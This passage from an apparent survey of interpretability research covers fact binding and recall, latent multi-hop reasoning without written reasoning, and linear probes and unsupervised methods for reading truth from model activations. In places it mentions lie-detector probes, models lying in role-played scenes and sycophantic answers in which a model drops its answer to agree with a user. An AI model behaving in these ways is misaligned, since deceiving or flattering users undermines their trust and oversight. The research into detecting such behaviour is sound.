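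In ordinary text, other sentences separate the facts. When the team inserted filler such as "this is a known fact", the formula still worked with small amounts of it. But with 10,000 tokens of filler, the lexical mechanism had weakened, and the positional signal had almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first group. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that this may explain why language models tend to overlook information in the middle of long texts.

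### Reading out whole statements

A linear probe trained to detect colours could show that a text mentions green, but not which object is green. Propositional probes, which Feng, Russell and Steinhardt introduced in 2024, use binding to recover the whole statement. Probes first identify the people, countries, occupations and so on at each token. The method then compares the activations using only the directions that carry binding information, and pairs each person with the property that matches best. From the prompt about Alice and Bob, it would produce lives-in(Alice, France) and lives-in(Bob, Thailand).

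This method comes closer to extracting what a model has understood from a text than a probe for a single property does. But it covers only the kinds of people, things and relations for which someone has trained a probe. It also relies on the model's labels being distinct, so it would probably be less reliable on long lists, where Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that the labels blur.

### Stored facts that questions cannot reach

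If a prompt says that Tim loves tea, a model can answer both "What does Tim love?" and "Who loves tea?". But it may be able to use a fact stored in its weights in only one direction, a failure that Berglund and colleagues named the reversal curse in 2023. For example, a model trained on sentences like "Olaf Brandt composed the Harbour Suite" may be able to say what Brandt composed, but not who composed the Harbour Suite. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, note that researchers have since seen the same failure in models trained on natural text as well as on invented facts.

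The failure fits Geva and colleagues' finding that a model recalling a fact gathers information about the subject at the subject's own position. Learning to gather facts about Brandt does not teach the model to gather anything at "the Harbour Suite". A developer can avoid the problem by stating the fact in both directions in the training text.

The wording of the training text also affects how a model links facts. Also in 2023, Allen-Zhu and Li trained small models on biographies of invented people. If each biography appeared in only one wording, a model could recite it but could answer hardly any questions about the person, even after training on questions about other people. When the biographies appeared in several wordings, with the sentences in different orders, the model could answer the questions. Probes suggested that this was because the model linked a fact to the person's name when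 the wording varied, but to the text just before the fact when there was only one wording.

Some developers now rewrite training text for this reason. A later part of the same series, *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025), uses an Nvidia collection that includes passages rewritten by language models. Nvidia reports that models trained on this collection score an average of 3 points higher than models trained on one collection without rewriting, and 7 points higher than models trained on another. The collections also differ in filtering, so rewriting may not account for the whole gain.

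A wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that a fact is missing, because the model may have stored the fact in a form that the question does not retrieve.

### Combining two facts learned separately

Some questions require a model to look up two stored facts in sequence, and researchers call each lookup a hop. Claude 3.5 Haiku made two hops when it went from Dallas to Texas to Austin. But a model may know the answer without the middle step if it saw the first and last items together in training. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. Texts that mention Johansson often mention the United States, so the researchers tried to exclude such questions.

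Balesni and colleagues avoided the problem by inventing the facts. They created 693 triplets, each with two people and a city. In one, Russ is married to Hay, who was born in a city called Showing. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on these facts. To prevent the failure that Allen-Zhu and Li had described, they worded each question and answer in 30 different ways.

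For 450 of the triplets, the training data also included two-hop questions, such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", to teach the models to combine facts. Some answers included written reasoning and some did not. For the other 243, the models learned only the single facts, and the team kept the two-hop questions for the test.

The models recalled the single facts perfectly. They also did well on the new two-hop questions when they could first write the intermediate fact, such as that Russ's spouse is Hay. When they had to answer immediately, none of the four did better than chance. The two open models showed no sign of even partial success, since the correct answers were no more probable than answers shuffled at random between the questions.

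The result changed when the team made the facts easier to combine:

| How the model got the two facts | Result without written reasoning |
|---|---|
| Both invented, in separate training documents | Chance |
| Both invented, in the same training document | Above chance |
| Both invented, in the prompt | Above chance |
| One invented, one learned in ordinary training | About 20% correct |

The second row is weak evidence of reasoning. If Russ and Showing always occur in the same document, the model can learn to link them directly and skip Hay. In the third row, the model doesn't need to recall anything from its weights, because attention can reach both facts in the text.

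The last row is the strongest evidence that models can combine stored facts. The team taught Llama 3 8B Instruct invented facts such as "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala", then asked who created her favourite language. Because she is invented, no shortcut could link her to Scala's creator. The model recalled more than 99 percent of the invented facts and about 65 percent of the real ones, so it correctly answered roughly a third of the questions for which it could recall both facts. These averages cover 17 sets of invented facts and 63 kinds of question.

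### Why the second lookup fails

One possible explanation is that the facts are stored in the wrong order. A model's layers run in sequence, so if Russ's marriage is stored in layer 20 and Hay's birthplace in layer 10, the model identifies Hay only after it has passed the layer it needs next. This cannot be the whole explanation, because about half of the pairs would be in the right order by chance, so accuracy would be around 50 percent.

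Balesni and colleagues tested the idea anyway. They trained only layers 0 to 12 of Llama 3 8B on the marriages and only layers 12 to 24 on the birthplaces, then trained all the layers on two-hop questions. Accuracy stayed at about chance. They also rewarded the model during training for representing Hay in its tenth layer when it read "Russ's spouse". The model learned to do this for the questions in its training data but not for new ones.

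Their own hypothesis is that a model represents Hay differently when Hay is the answer than when Hay is the subject. Learning that Russ married Hay teaches the model to produce the word "Hay", while learning where Hay was born teaches it to respond to that word. Written reasoning connects the two because the model writes the name and then reads it. Without that step, the representation the model formed to produce "Hay" may not work for looking up where Hay was born.

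Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found evidence for a mismatch of this kind. They trained a small eight-layer transformer from scratch on artificial facts made of symbols. It learned every single fact, but only some of these facts also appeared in two-hop training examples. On new two-hop questions, the result depended on the second fact:

| First fact had appeared in two-hop examples | Second fact had appeared in two-hop examples | Accuracy on new combinations |
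|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Perfect after long training |
| No | Yes | Improved later in training |
| Yes | No | Near chance |
| No | No | Near chance |

By layer 5, the model had usually computed the middle item, the equivalent of Hay. The upper layers then had to look up the second fact, but training on single facts had not prepared them to do so. For a single fact, the lower layers had already found the answer, and the upper layers only turned it into an output. Zhang and colleagues showed this by fitting a linear formula that predicts the last layer from layer 5. The formula was almost exact for single facts and much less accurate for two-hop questions.

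This account fits much of what Balesni and colleagues found, although neither team tested the connection. The 243 held-out triplets correspond to the last row of the table, since neither fact had appeared in a two-hop example. A real fact about Scala is more like the second row, because ordinary text may well have trained the model to use it as a second step. The account would also explain why forcing the order did not help. The upper layers had learned Hay's birthplace from questions that contained the written name, not from a representation of Hay that the lower layers had just computed.

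Zhang and colleagues tried two remedies. They first trained the upper layers further on single facts, given as activations instead of words, which greatly improved both failing cases. They then made the top four layers share their weights with the bottom four, so that the model ran the same layers twice. This looped model succeeded on all four kinds of question because it could look up any fact from the first pass again on the second. The main experiments used a tiny model and artificial data, but the team reports that looping also helped with real text.

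### Two hops within a prompt

Small models can fail at two-hop reasoning even when the prompt contains all the facts they need. Allen-Zhu trained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion weights from scratch, each on 1 to 2 trillion tokens. The test prompt gave the birth years of three people, then linked three others to them with statements such as "Bob was born in the same year as Ann". It ended with the name of one of the other three, and the model had to supply that person's birth year.

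Guessing among the three years would be right 33.3 percent of the time. Only the transformers with 8 billion weights did clearly better, at about 50 percent, and they lost most of that advantage when 500 tokens of unrelated text separated the statements. All the other models stayed within 5 percentage points of chance. When the prompt stated the year directly and contained no unrelated text, every model found it at least 99 percent of the time. The models could therefore retrieve a single fact, but had difficulty with the extra step of connecting the statements.

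These were base models, and Allen-Zhu expects larger ones trained on more data may do better. The study recommends including simple reasoning examples early in training, because later training tends to improve skills a model already has, and adding missing ones then may be difficult.

### Multi-hop questions in the largest models

The largest commercial models can now make several hops without writing anything down. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, tested them on questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. The two facts are unlikely to occur together in a text, and always giving the most common answer would score below 5 percent:

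| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

No model did much better than chance on four hops. The figures for Opus 4 and Gemini come from prompts that followed the question with the numbers from 1 to 300. These numbers contain no information about the answer, but they give the model more positions at which to compute before it replies. Without the added numbers, Gemini scored 46 percent on two hops and 18 percent on three. Gemini's scores are also less certain than the others because users cannot switch off its reasoning, so Greenblatt discouraged reasoning through the prompt and counted any response with visible reasoning as wrong.

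Recalling the facts seems to be a large part of the difficulty. When the prompt included tables of all the necessary facts and repeated both the tables and the question, Claude Opus 4.5 answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly and more than 75 percent of the four-hop ones. Having to work in sequence also matters, since models were better at adding up several recalled numbers than at using each fact to find the next.

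OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra goes further. Subramani, in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, compared it with the company's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 prompts, running each at least 20 times and checking that neither model used any reasoning tokens. Four of the prompts ask for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The inventor is the one after whom a capital city's airport is named, and each prompt starts one step further back:

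| Starting point | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The farthest-downstream capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same capital, on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same capital, on the longest river through Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Subramani puts Astra's limit at roughly four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly rare, compared with two or three for Sol. This is an informal estimate from a small number of questions, and a model may sometimes skip a step. Still, Subramani made up many of the questions for the test, so Astra is unlikely to have memorised their answers.

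Astra's reported looped design may be part of the reason. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) explains that a looped transformer produces no text between passes. Subramani suggests that looping gives the model several chances to look up facts stored in its early layers, much as it did for Zhang and colleagues' small model.

Looping could also help with calculations that need no stored facts. Baert (2026), in *Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth*, gave OpenAI models long chains of simple calculations in the prompt and asked for only the final result. Astra handled chains roughly four times as long as Sol did before its accuracy fell to 50 percent. Astra sometimes seemed to predict the result statistically without doing every step, but on versions designed to prevent this, it still handled chains about three times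 as long.

OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki has said that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, yet Astra completed chains about seven times as long as GPT-4 did in the original test. Baert suspects that early passes at one token may be able to use the results of later passes at previous tokens, which would let a hidden calculation continue from token to token. OpenAI has not published enough about the design to confirm or rule this out.

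## Reading truth from activations with labelled examples

If a model can recall and combine facts without writing anything down, its activations may also differ between true and false statements it reads. The most direct way to test this is to give the model statements that people have labelled true or false and train a probe to predict the labels from the activations.

### How to find a truth direction

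The method starts with statements that the model very likely knows to be true or false. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) used simple, uncontroversial sentences such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" (false). With harder sentences, a wrong prediction could mean that the probe had failed or that the model did not know the answer.

The researcher then runs the model on one statement at a time and records the residual stream at the last token, usually the full stop, because earlier positions cannot hold information about the whole sentence. Marks and Tegmark checked this choice in Meta's open model Llama-2-13B. They gave it a prompt that ends by asking whether "The city of Chicago is in Canada" is true, and copied in activations, one at a time, from the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago". The copies that pushed the answer towards "TRUE" came from the city's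 name, the end of the statement, and the end of the prompt, where the model was about to answer. Marks and Tegmark concluded that the activations at the end of the statement probably represent whether it is true.

The next step is to choose a layer. Marks and Tegmark chose the deepest layer at which the end of the statement still affected the answer, which was layer 15 in Llama-2-13B. Other researchers choose the layer where true and false statements lie furthest apart relative to the spread within each group.

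Two common ways to fit the direction are logistic regression and the difference of means. Logistic regression adjusts the weights of a linear probe until its predictions match the labels as well as possible. Bertolazzi and colleagues used the difference of means for validity. For truth, it is the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones.

The two can give different answers. Suppose that an activation has only two numbers. Truth adds (1, 0) for a true statement and subtracts it for a false one, while an unrelated property, the size of the city, adds or subtracts (1, 1):

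| Statement | Activation | Score along (1, 0) | Score along (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, large city | (2, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| True, small city | (0, −1) | 0 | 1 |
| False, large city | (0, 1) | 0 | −1 |
| False, small city | (−2, −1) | −2 | −1 |

The difference of means is (2, 0), which points exactly along the truth direction but leaves two of the statements tied. Logistic regression moves towards (1, −1), which cancels out city size and classifies every statement correctly but isn't the truth direction. In Marks and Tegmark's experiments, the two methods were about equally accurate, but the difference-of-means direction had more effect on the model's output. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) compares both methods with a support vector machine, which separates the two groups by the widest possible gap, and with a small neural network.

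Finally, the researcher tests the probe on a topic that was not in its training data. A probe trained on cities and chemical elements may have learned something specific to those topics, which would not help it with Spanish vocabulary.

### Early results

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained a small neural network to tell true statements from false ones using activations from OPT-6.7B, another open model from Meta. Their 6,084 statements covered six topics, including animals, companies and inventions, and they tested the network on a topic left out of its training. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated the experiment on LLaMA-30B, and their probes judged between 69 and 88 percent of the statements on those topics correctly.

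Marks and Tegmark showed that a linear probe can distinguish true statements from false ones using a model's activations. When they plotted the activations of Llama-2-13B and Llama-2-70B along the two directions of greatest variation, the true and false statements formed separate groups. In Llama-2-7B, number comparisons grouped by superficial features instead, such as whether they contained "eighty".

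Negated sentences help to rule out the possibility that a model trained to predict text represents only how likely a sentence is. Llama-2-70B rates "France" as the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in", although it makes the sentence false. The correlation between truth and the probability the model assigns was 0.85 for ordinary statements about cities but −0.63 for negated ones. A probe that classifies both kinds correctly therefore cannot be measuring probability alone.

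Also in 2023, Li and colleagues used linear probes in *Inference-Time Intervention* to find where truthfulness could be read from a model's activations. They then steered the model by shifting those activations along truth directions while it answered questions, which made its answers more truthful.

### The failure on negated statements

Levinstein and Herrmann put "not" into some of Azaria and Mitchell's statements, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". They tested probes from three late layers of LLaMA-30B:

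| Topic | Ordinary statements | Negated statements | Negated statements, after adding negated examples from the other topic to the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

A probe that had learned nothing useful about negated statements would score about 50 percent. Most of these probes did worse, so they must have picked up a feature that correlates with truth in ordinary sentences and with falsehood in negated ones. Marks and Tegmark suggest close association as one candidate. "Paris" and "France" are closely associated whether the sentence says that Paris is in France or that it is not.

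Levinstein and Herrmann also raise a problem that more negated examples would not solve. People can only label statements they can check, and on those statements truth coincides with many other properties, such as being commonly believed, easy to verify online or written in the style of Wikipedia. A probe could detect any of these instead of truth and still score well. Researchers can design a dataset to rule out some of the alternatives, but not all. Labels can also be wrong or debatable. Azaria and Mitchell's data includes the statement that humans have five senses, which is not clearly true.

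### Two directions instead of one

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure on negation with two directions. The general truth direction, t_G, points from false to true in every sentence. The polarity-sensitive direction, t_P, points from false to true in affirmative sentences and from true to false in negated ones. They model the activation as:

a = μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P

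Here μ is the average activation for the dataset, τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. This gives four cases:

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | μ + t_G + t_P | μ − t_G − t_P |
| Negated | μ + t_G − t_P | μ − t_G + t_P |

Subtracting the means of affirmative statements gives a direction proportional to t_G + t_P. True and false negated statements differ along t_G − t_P. How well the affirmative direction separates them depends on the dot product of the two:

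(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

The probe works on negated statements if t_G is longer than t_P. If the two are equally long, it does no better than chance, and if t_P is longer, it gives the wrong answer.

Training on both affirmative and negated statements lets researchers estimate the general and polarity-sensitive truth directions separately. Bürger and colleagues did this at layer 12 of Llama-3-8B with six topics, leaving out one topic at a time. The general direction classified both kinds of statement well, while the polarity-sensitive direction misclassified nearly every negated statement. They found the same structure in Gemma-7B and Llama-2-13B.

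Much of the improvement came from the training data. On new topics, their detector was 93.9 percent accurate, but ordinary logistic regression trained on the same mixture reached 94.5 percent. The detector did better than logistic regression on statements joined by "and" or "or" (75.1 against 70.2 percent) and on 104 replies in which Llama-3-8B either lied or told the truth in short role-played scenes (95 against 79 percent). However, *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) later found that many such probes fail when a model plays a character with false beliefs.

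The general direction also exists in Qwen3-32B, a larger and newer model, where *Social Priors* (2026) reports an AUROC of 1 at layer 49 for both affirmative and negated statements. The same direction had a median AUROC of 0.96 in 15 fine-tuned versions of the model. But when the cut-off let through only 1 percent of false statements, the probe recognised only half of the true ones in the median version. A probe with a high AUROC can therefore still miss many true statements when false alarms have to be rare.

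### How the direction changes from layer to layer

Bürger and colleagues studied one layer of each model. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained a separate probe at every layer of four models: Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, all in the versions trained to follow instructions. They also arranged their statements by how much work it takes to check them:

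| Task | What the model has to check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| F0 | One fact | Paris is in France |
| F1 | One negated fact | Paris is not in Australia |
| F2 | Two facts | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany |
| F3 | A count over two cities | Exactly 2 of these are in France: Paris, Marseille |
| F4 | A count over five cities | Exactly 2 of these five are in Germany |
| F5 | Two counts over six cities | Exactly 2 of these six are in Germany and 1 is in Greece |
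| A1 | One arithmetic operation | 37 + 15 = 52 |
| A2 | Two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 |
| A3 | Three operations | (37 + 15) / (12 − 8) = 13 |

In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, probes trained on plain statements (F0) were nearly perfect on other plain statements from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements (F1), the same probes had an AUROC close to 0 between layers 4 and 10, so they ranked almost every false statement above the true ones. In the middle layers, probes trained only on plain statements also worked on negated ones.

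To explain the change, Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variation lay along each of Bürger's two directions. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction accounted for about 0.38 of it and the general direction for about 0.1. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues had chosen, each accounted for about 0.33. By layer 16, the general direction accounted for more than the polarity-sensitive one, whose share was shrinking. We would expect this from the dot product above, because a direction's share of the variation grows with the square of its length.

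The two-direction result is therefore correct for layer 12, but it describes a stage of the computation, not a fixed way that models represent truth. Marks and Tegmark had already seen signs of this in Llama-2-13B, using ordinary and negated statements about cities. The directions that separated true from false statements in the two groups were opposite in the early layers, perpendicular later on, and finally the same.

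The early layers do seem to process the word "not". *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) finds that early attention layers move information about "not" to the position of the word it negates, and that later layers play little role in negation. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) reports that probes in the middle layers can tell affirmative from negated sentences perfectly, and that most of these probes also work in other languages. The early layers may therefore contain both the association between Paris and France and the presence of "not" before the model combines them to represent whether the whole sentence is true.

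### When the model has to work out the answer

Truth becomes readable in later layers when the model has to compute it. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes for F0 to F3 were almost perfect by the early to middle layers. Probes for arithmetic and for the longer counts improved only in later layers, and most of them never became as accurate.

The AUROC fell from about 1 with two cities in the list to about 0.8 with three, and it fell very little further with four or five. With two cities, the model can check whether both are in the named country without counting. A probe for F3 also transferred poorly to F4, with an AUROC of 0.57, although a probe trained on F4 reached 0.82. In arithmetic, a probe for two operations scored below 0.65 on three.

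Poulis and colleagues argue that the poor transfer from F3 to F4 cannot be due to the model's inability to do the task, because a probe trained on F4 can read truth there. But that probe scores only 0.82, and it may also use clues that occur only in F4. The team did not test whether the models themselves could classify the harder statements correctly. If a model has not computed whether (37 + 15) / (12 − 8) is 13 by the full stop, its activations there do not contain the answer a probe is meant to detect. Harder statements were also longer, so part of the decline could come from their length.

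At layer 25, a probe trained only on single sums transferred surprisingly well to the simple statements about cities (F0 to F2), with an average AUROC of 0.96, even though those statements share almost no wording with arithmetic. This is some of the best evidence in the study for a direction that represents more than one kind of truth.

### How instructions change the direction

Most earlier studies gave the model a bare statement. Poulis and colleagues compared this with a prompt that puts "Is the following correct?" before the statement and "Answer:" after it. For the simple factual tasks, the truth directions from the two versions were almost perpendicular. Probes trained on bare statements lost accuracy on the new prompts, especially for counting tasks. For plain and negated facts, accuracy fell sharply at some layers. The truth directions were similar across four different wordings of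 the instruction.

The team tested which part of the prompt was responsible. Replacing the final colon with a full stop made little difference. Removing "Answer:" and keeping the question gave a direction close to the one for bare statements, so asking about correctness was not enough by itself. When they kept "Answer:" but replaced the question with "Read the following sentence." or a meaningless phrase, the direction still moved, though less. A plausible explanation is that "Answer:" leads the model to prepare a reply, while a bare statement only leads it to continue the text.

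Instructions also improved some kinds of transfer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the single-sum probes' average AUROC on simple facts rose from 0.96 to 1, and the two-operation probes' average rose to 0.96. In the Gemma models, the clearest gains were for probes trained on counting. No instruction made probes for simple facts work reliably on the longer counts.

Poulis and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Schouten and colleagues that adding a premise before a statement can also change how a probe classifies it. A probe that works on isolated sentences may therefore fail in a conversation, where every sentence has a context. The models that Poulis and colleagues studied have at most 9 billion weights, and none of them is a reasoning model.

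### What a probe's score has to beat

Even a linear probe can memorise its training data if it has more weights than training examples. Poulis and colleagues' probes for Llama-3.1-8B had more weights than examples when they were trained on 1,116 statements about cities. Only a probe's score on new examples is informative, and even that can be misleading if the new examples resemble the training examples.

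In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks to detect this kind of memorisation. They gave each word an arbitrary label and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. A language model cannot have learned these labels, so a probe can only predict them by memorising which word has which label. They then compared the scores:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

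A flexible probe may do well on both, in which case its high accuracy says little about the model.

Choosing the best layer can also inflate a score. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) measures this effect in Qwen2.5-1.5B by shuffling the labels. The AUROC with shuffled labels averaged 0.588 and exceeded 0.664 in one shuffle out of 20. The direction found with the real labels scored 0.938, well above what a lucky choice of layer could explain.

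The words themselves may also give the answer away. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, calculates a floor for each probe, the score that a classifier can reach without using the language model at all. For truth probes, this classifier sees only short sequences of letters and words from the statement. Garg then asks how much of the remaining distance the probe covers:

share recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

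Wording alone gave accuracy close to chance on most of Marks and Tegmark's datasets, but 97 to 99 percent on number comparisons, because a statement that begins "Ninety-five is larger than" is usually true whatever comes next. A probe trained and tested on those comparisons therefore shows almost nothing about the model.

Transfer between datasets is a better test, because clues in the wording of one dataset are less likely to help with another. Garg compared the floors with the accuracy that Marks and Tegmark had published for their difference-of-means probes:

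| Trained on | Tested on | Wording only | Llama-2-13B | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Ordinary and negated cities | Negated Spanish translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Ordinary cities | Negated cities | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

In the second row, the probe on Llama-2-70B recovered (0.99 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 98 percent, of the possible improvement over wording alone. The first two rows support Marks and Tegmark's claim that a truth direction can carry over to a new subject, but the last two do not. In those two rows, the clues in the wording reverse between training and testing, so the floor falls below chance, and the probes' predictions often reversed too. The successful probes had all trained on statements of opposite kinds, such as "larger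 than" together with "smaller than".

Beating the floor shows that the activations contain information beyond the wording, but that information could be about which words go together rather than about what is true. The test on negated translations makes this less likely, because a probe that only measured association would have scored below chance on it. The floor is also an estimate, and a better text classifier might raise it.

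These checks also matter for practical tools such as hallucination detectors, which use a model's activations to find invented claims in its answers. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) found that a misleading correlation in one popular dataset explained much of the success of the detectors they tested. After they corrected for it, the best detectors did no better than linear probes, and all of them were close to guessing on new kinds of data.

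### One direction, several or a spectrum

If a probe learns whatever separates true from false statements in its training data, more varied data should leave fewer misleading patterns for it to learn. Junteng Liu and colleagues tested this in 2024. A probe trained on one dataset lost about 25 percent of its accuracy on other tasks, while probes trained on more than 40 datasets transferred reliably.

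In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B for five kinds of truth: truth by definition, truth about the world, logical truth, truth within a work of fiction (such as Frodo carrying the One Ring to Mordor) and ethical acceptability. A probe trained on any one kind also worked well on the other four.

The probes failed on two further datasets, with AUROCs of about 0.55. One contained sycophantic answers, in which the model had dropped its original answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. In the other, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, and the researchers counted true statements as lies because the model had disobeyed that instruction. This second failure depends partly on how the researchers defined a lie, since a probe that tracked literal truth perfectly would score 0. A score of 0.55 means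 that the probes did not consistently track either literal truth or obedience to the instruction.

When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the datasets together, it did well on every one. They conclude that a general direction exists even where probes trained on a single dataset fail to find it. They also found narrower directions by removing the general ones from the activations and training probes on what remained. These probes worked on one kind of truth and were close to chance on the rest. In another experiment, they removed the information that reveals one kind of truth and retrained the probes for the other kinds. The retrained probes transferred to some kinds of truth but not to others. On this view, a model has truth directions at every level of generality, from those that cover all the datasets to those that cover only one.

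The spectrum also explains how earlier studies could disagree. Some reported that truth directions from different tasks are nearly perpendicular, among them *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025), which concerns whether a model's own answers are correct. But the angle between two probes can mislead, because it gives equal importance to directions in which the activations hardly vary. Suppose that two probes have the weights a = (1, 3) and b = (1, −3). Their ordinary cosine is −0.8, so they seem to be near opposites. If the activations have a variance of 100 in the first number and 1 in the second, a fairer comparison weights each number by its variance:

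(100 × 1 × 1 + 1 × 3 × −3) / (100 × 1² + 1 × 3²) = 91 / 109 ≈ 0.83

In practice, the two probes would usually agree. Across pairs of datasets, this weighted cosine explained 98 percent of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56 percent for the ordinary cosine.

The evidence for the most general direction is weaker than it looks. Suppose a model represented truth in geography along (1, 0) and truth in fiction along (0, 1). The direction (1, 1) would separate true from false statements in both, even though the model represented the two separately. Ying and colleagues suggest that a probe trained on all the data may find a sum of this kind. Steering along their general direction made the model's answers slightly worse, while steering along most of the narrower ones helped slightly. Their general direction also cannot represent literal truth alone, because it had to classify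 true statements as lies when the prompt asked for dishonesty.

This explanation works less well when a probe transfers to a kind of statement absent from its training data. Training on definitions gives the probe no examples of fiction to combine with them, and training on number comparisons gives it no Spanish vocabulary. Successful transfer in these cases shows that subjects share some structure, so they cannot each have a wholly separate direction. But the reversals on negated statements, the failures on counting and the shift after "Answer:" show that no single direction works at every layer and in every context.

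Training also changes the structure. Probes for four of the kinds of truth detected sycophantic answers with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base version of Llama-70B but only 0.62 in the chat version. The best current description is a spectrum of partly shared directions whose makeup depends on the model, layer and prompt.

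## Finding truth without labels

The labels for a supervised probe come from people, but a model's knowledge would be most useful on questions people cannot answer, such as whether a long program contains a hidden flaw. Labels from people who are often wrong are a poor substitute for correct ones. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, compared the two on one task. They showed five annotators pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and asked which was the man's. The annotators were right about 60 percent of the time on the test questions. Llama-3.1-70B was right about 80 percent of the time after training on correct labels, but scored well below that when its prompt contained the annotators' labels.

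### Contrast-Consistent Search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, replaced labels with a rule of logic, that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search or CCS, trains a linear probe on yes-or-no questions without using the answers:

1. Write each question twice to make a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" (x+) and "Are cats mammals? No" (x−).
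2. Run the model on both versions and record its activations at the last token.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" version and the average "No" activation from every "No" version.
4. Train the probe to give each version a probability of being true, p(x+) and p(x−), that makes the loss below as small as possible.
5. To answer a question, average p(x+) and 1 − p(x−), and answer "yes" if the result is above 0.5.

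Without step 3, a probe could do perfectly just by recognising the last word. It would give every "Yes" version a probability of 1 and every "No" version a probability of 0, so it would answer "yes" to everything.

The loss for one pair is:

(p(x+) − (1 − p(x−)))² + min(p(x+), p(x−))²

The first term is smallest when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is smallest when one of them is close to 0, which stops the probe from settling on 0.5 for everything. If a probe gives 0.8 and 0.3 for the question about cats, the loss is (0.8 − 0.7)² + 0.3² = 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10, and the averaged answer is (0.8 + 0.7) / 2 = 0.75, or "yes". Other outputs compare as follows:

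| p(x+) | p(x−) | Loss | Averaged answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.75 (yes) |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.25 (no) |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 (undecided) |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.45 | 0.50 (undecided) |

The top two rows have the same loss but opposite answers, so CCS can separate two groups of statements without showing which group is true. Burns and colleagues used the labels to make this one choice by trying both possibilities on the test questions and reporting the higher accuracy.

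On ten datasets, CCS averaged 71.2 percent accuracy, compared with 67.2 percent for zero-shot answering, in which the model answers directly with no examples in the prompt. A supervised probe reached 83.7 percent. These averages cover five early models, such as GPT-J.

The team also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions. This lowered the accuracy of direct answers from UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while CCS went from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. The models behaved much the same when the added answers were correct, so UnifiedQA's accuracy may have dropped only because the prompt was unusual. The results suggest that CCS reads the model's knowledge rather than its output, but this other explanation weakens that evidence.

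The CCS loss may contribute little to accuracy. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which data vary most, reached 70.1 percent accuracy on the differences between the two halves of each pair, without any consistency rule. *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (Roger, 2023) adds that probes with random weights averaged 75 percent on some easy datasets, partly because they too were scored on the better of two possible directions. Burns replied that CCS reached about 95 percent in such cases, with about a fifth as many errors as the random probes.

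### Why consistency does not single out truth

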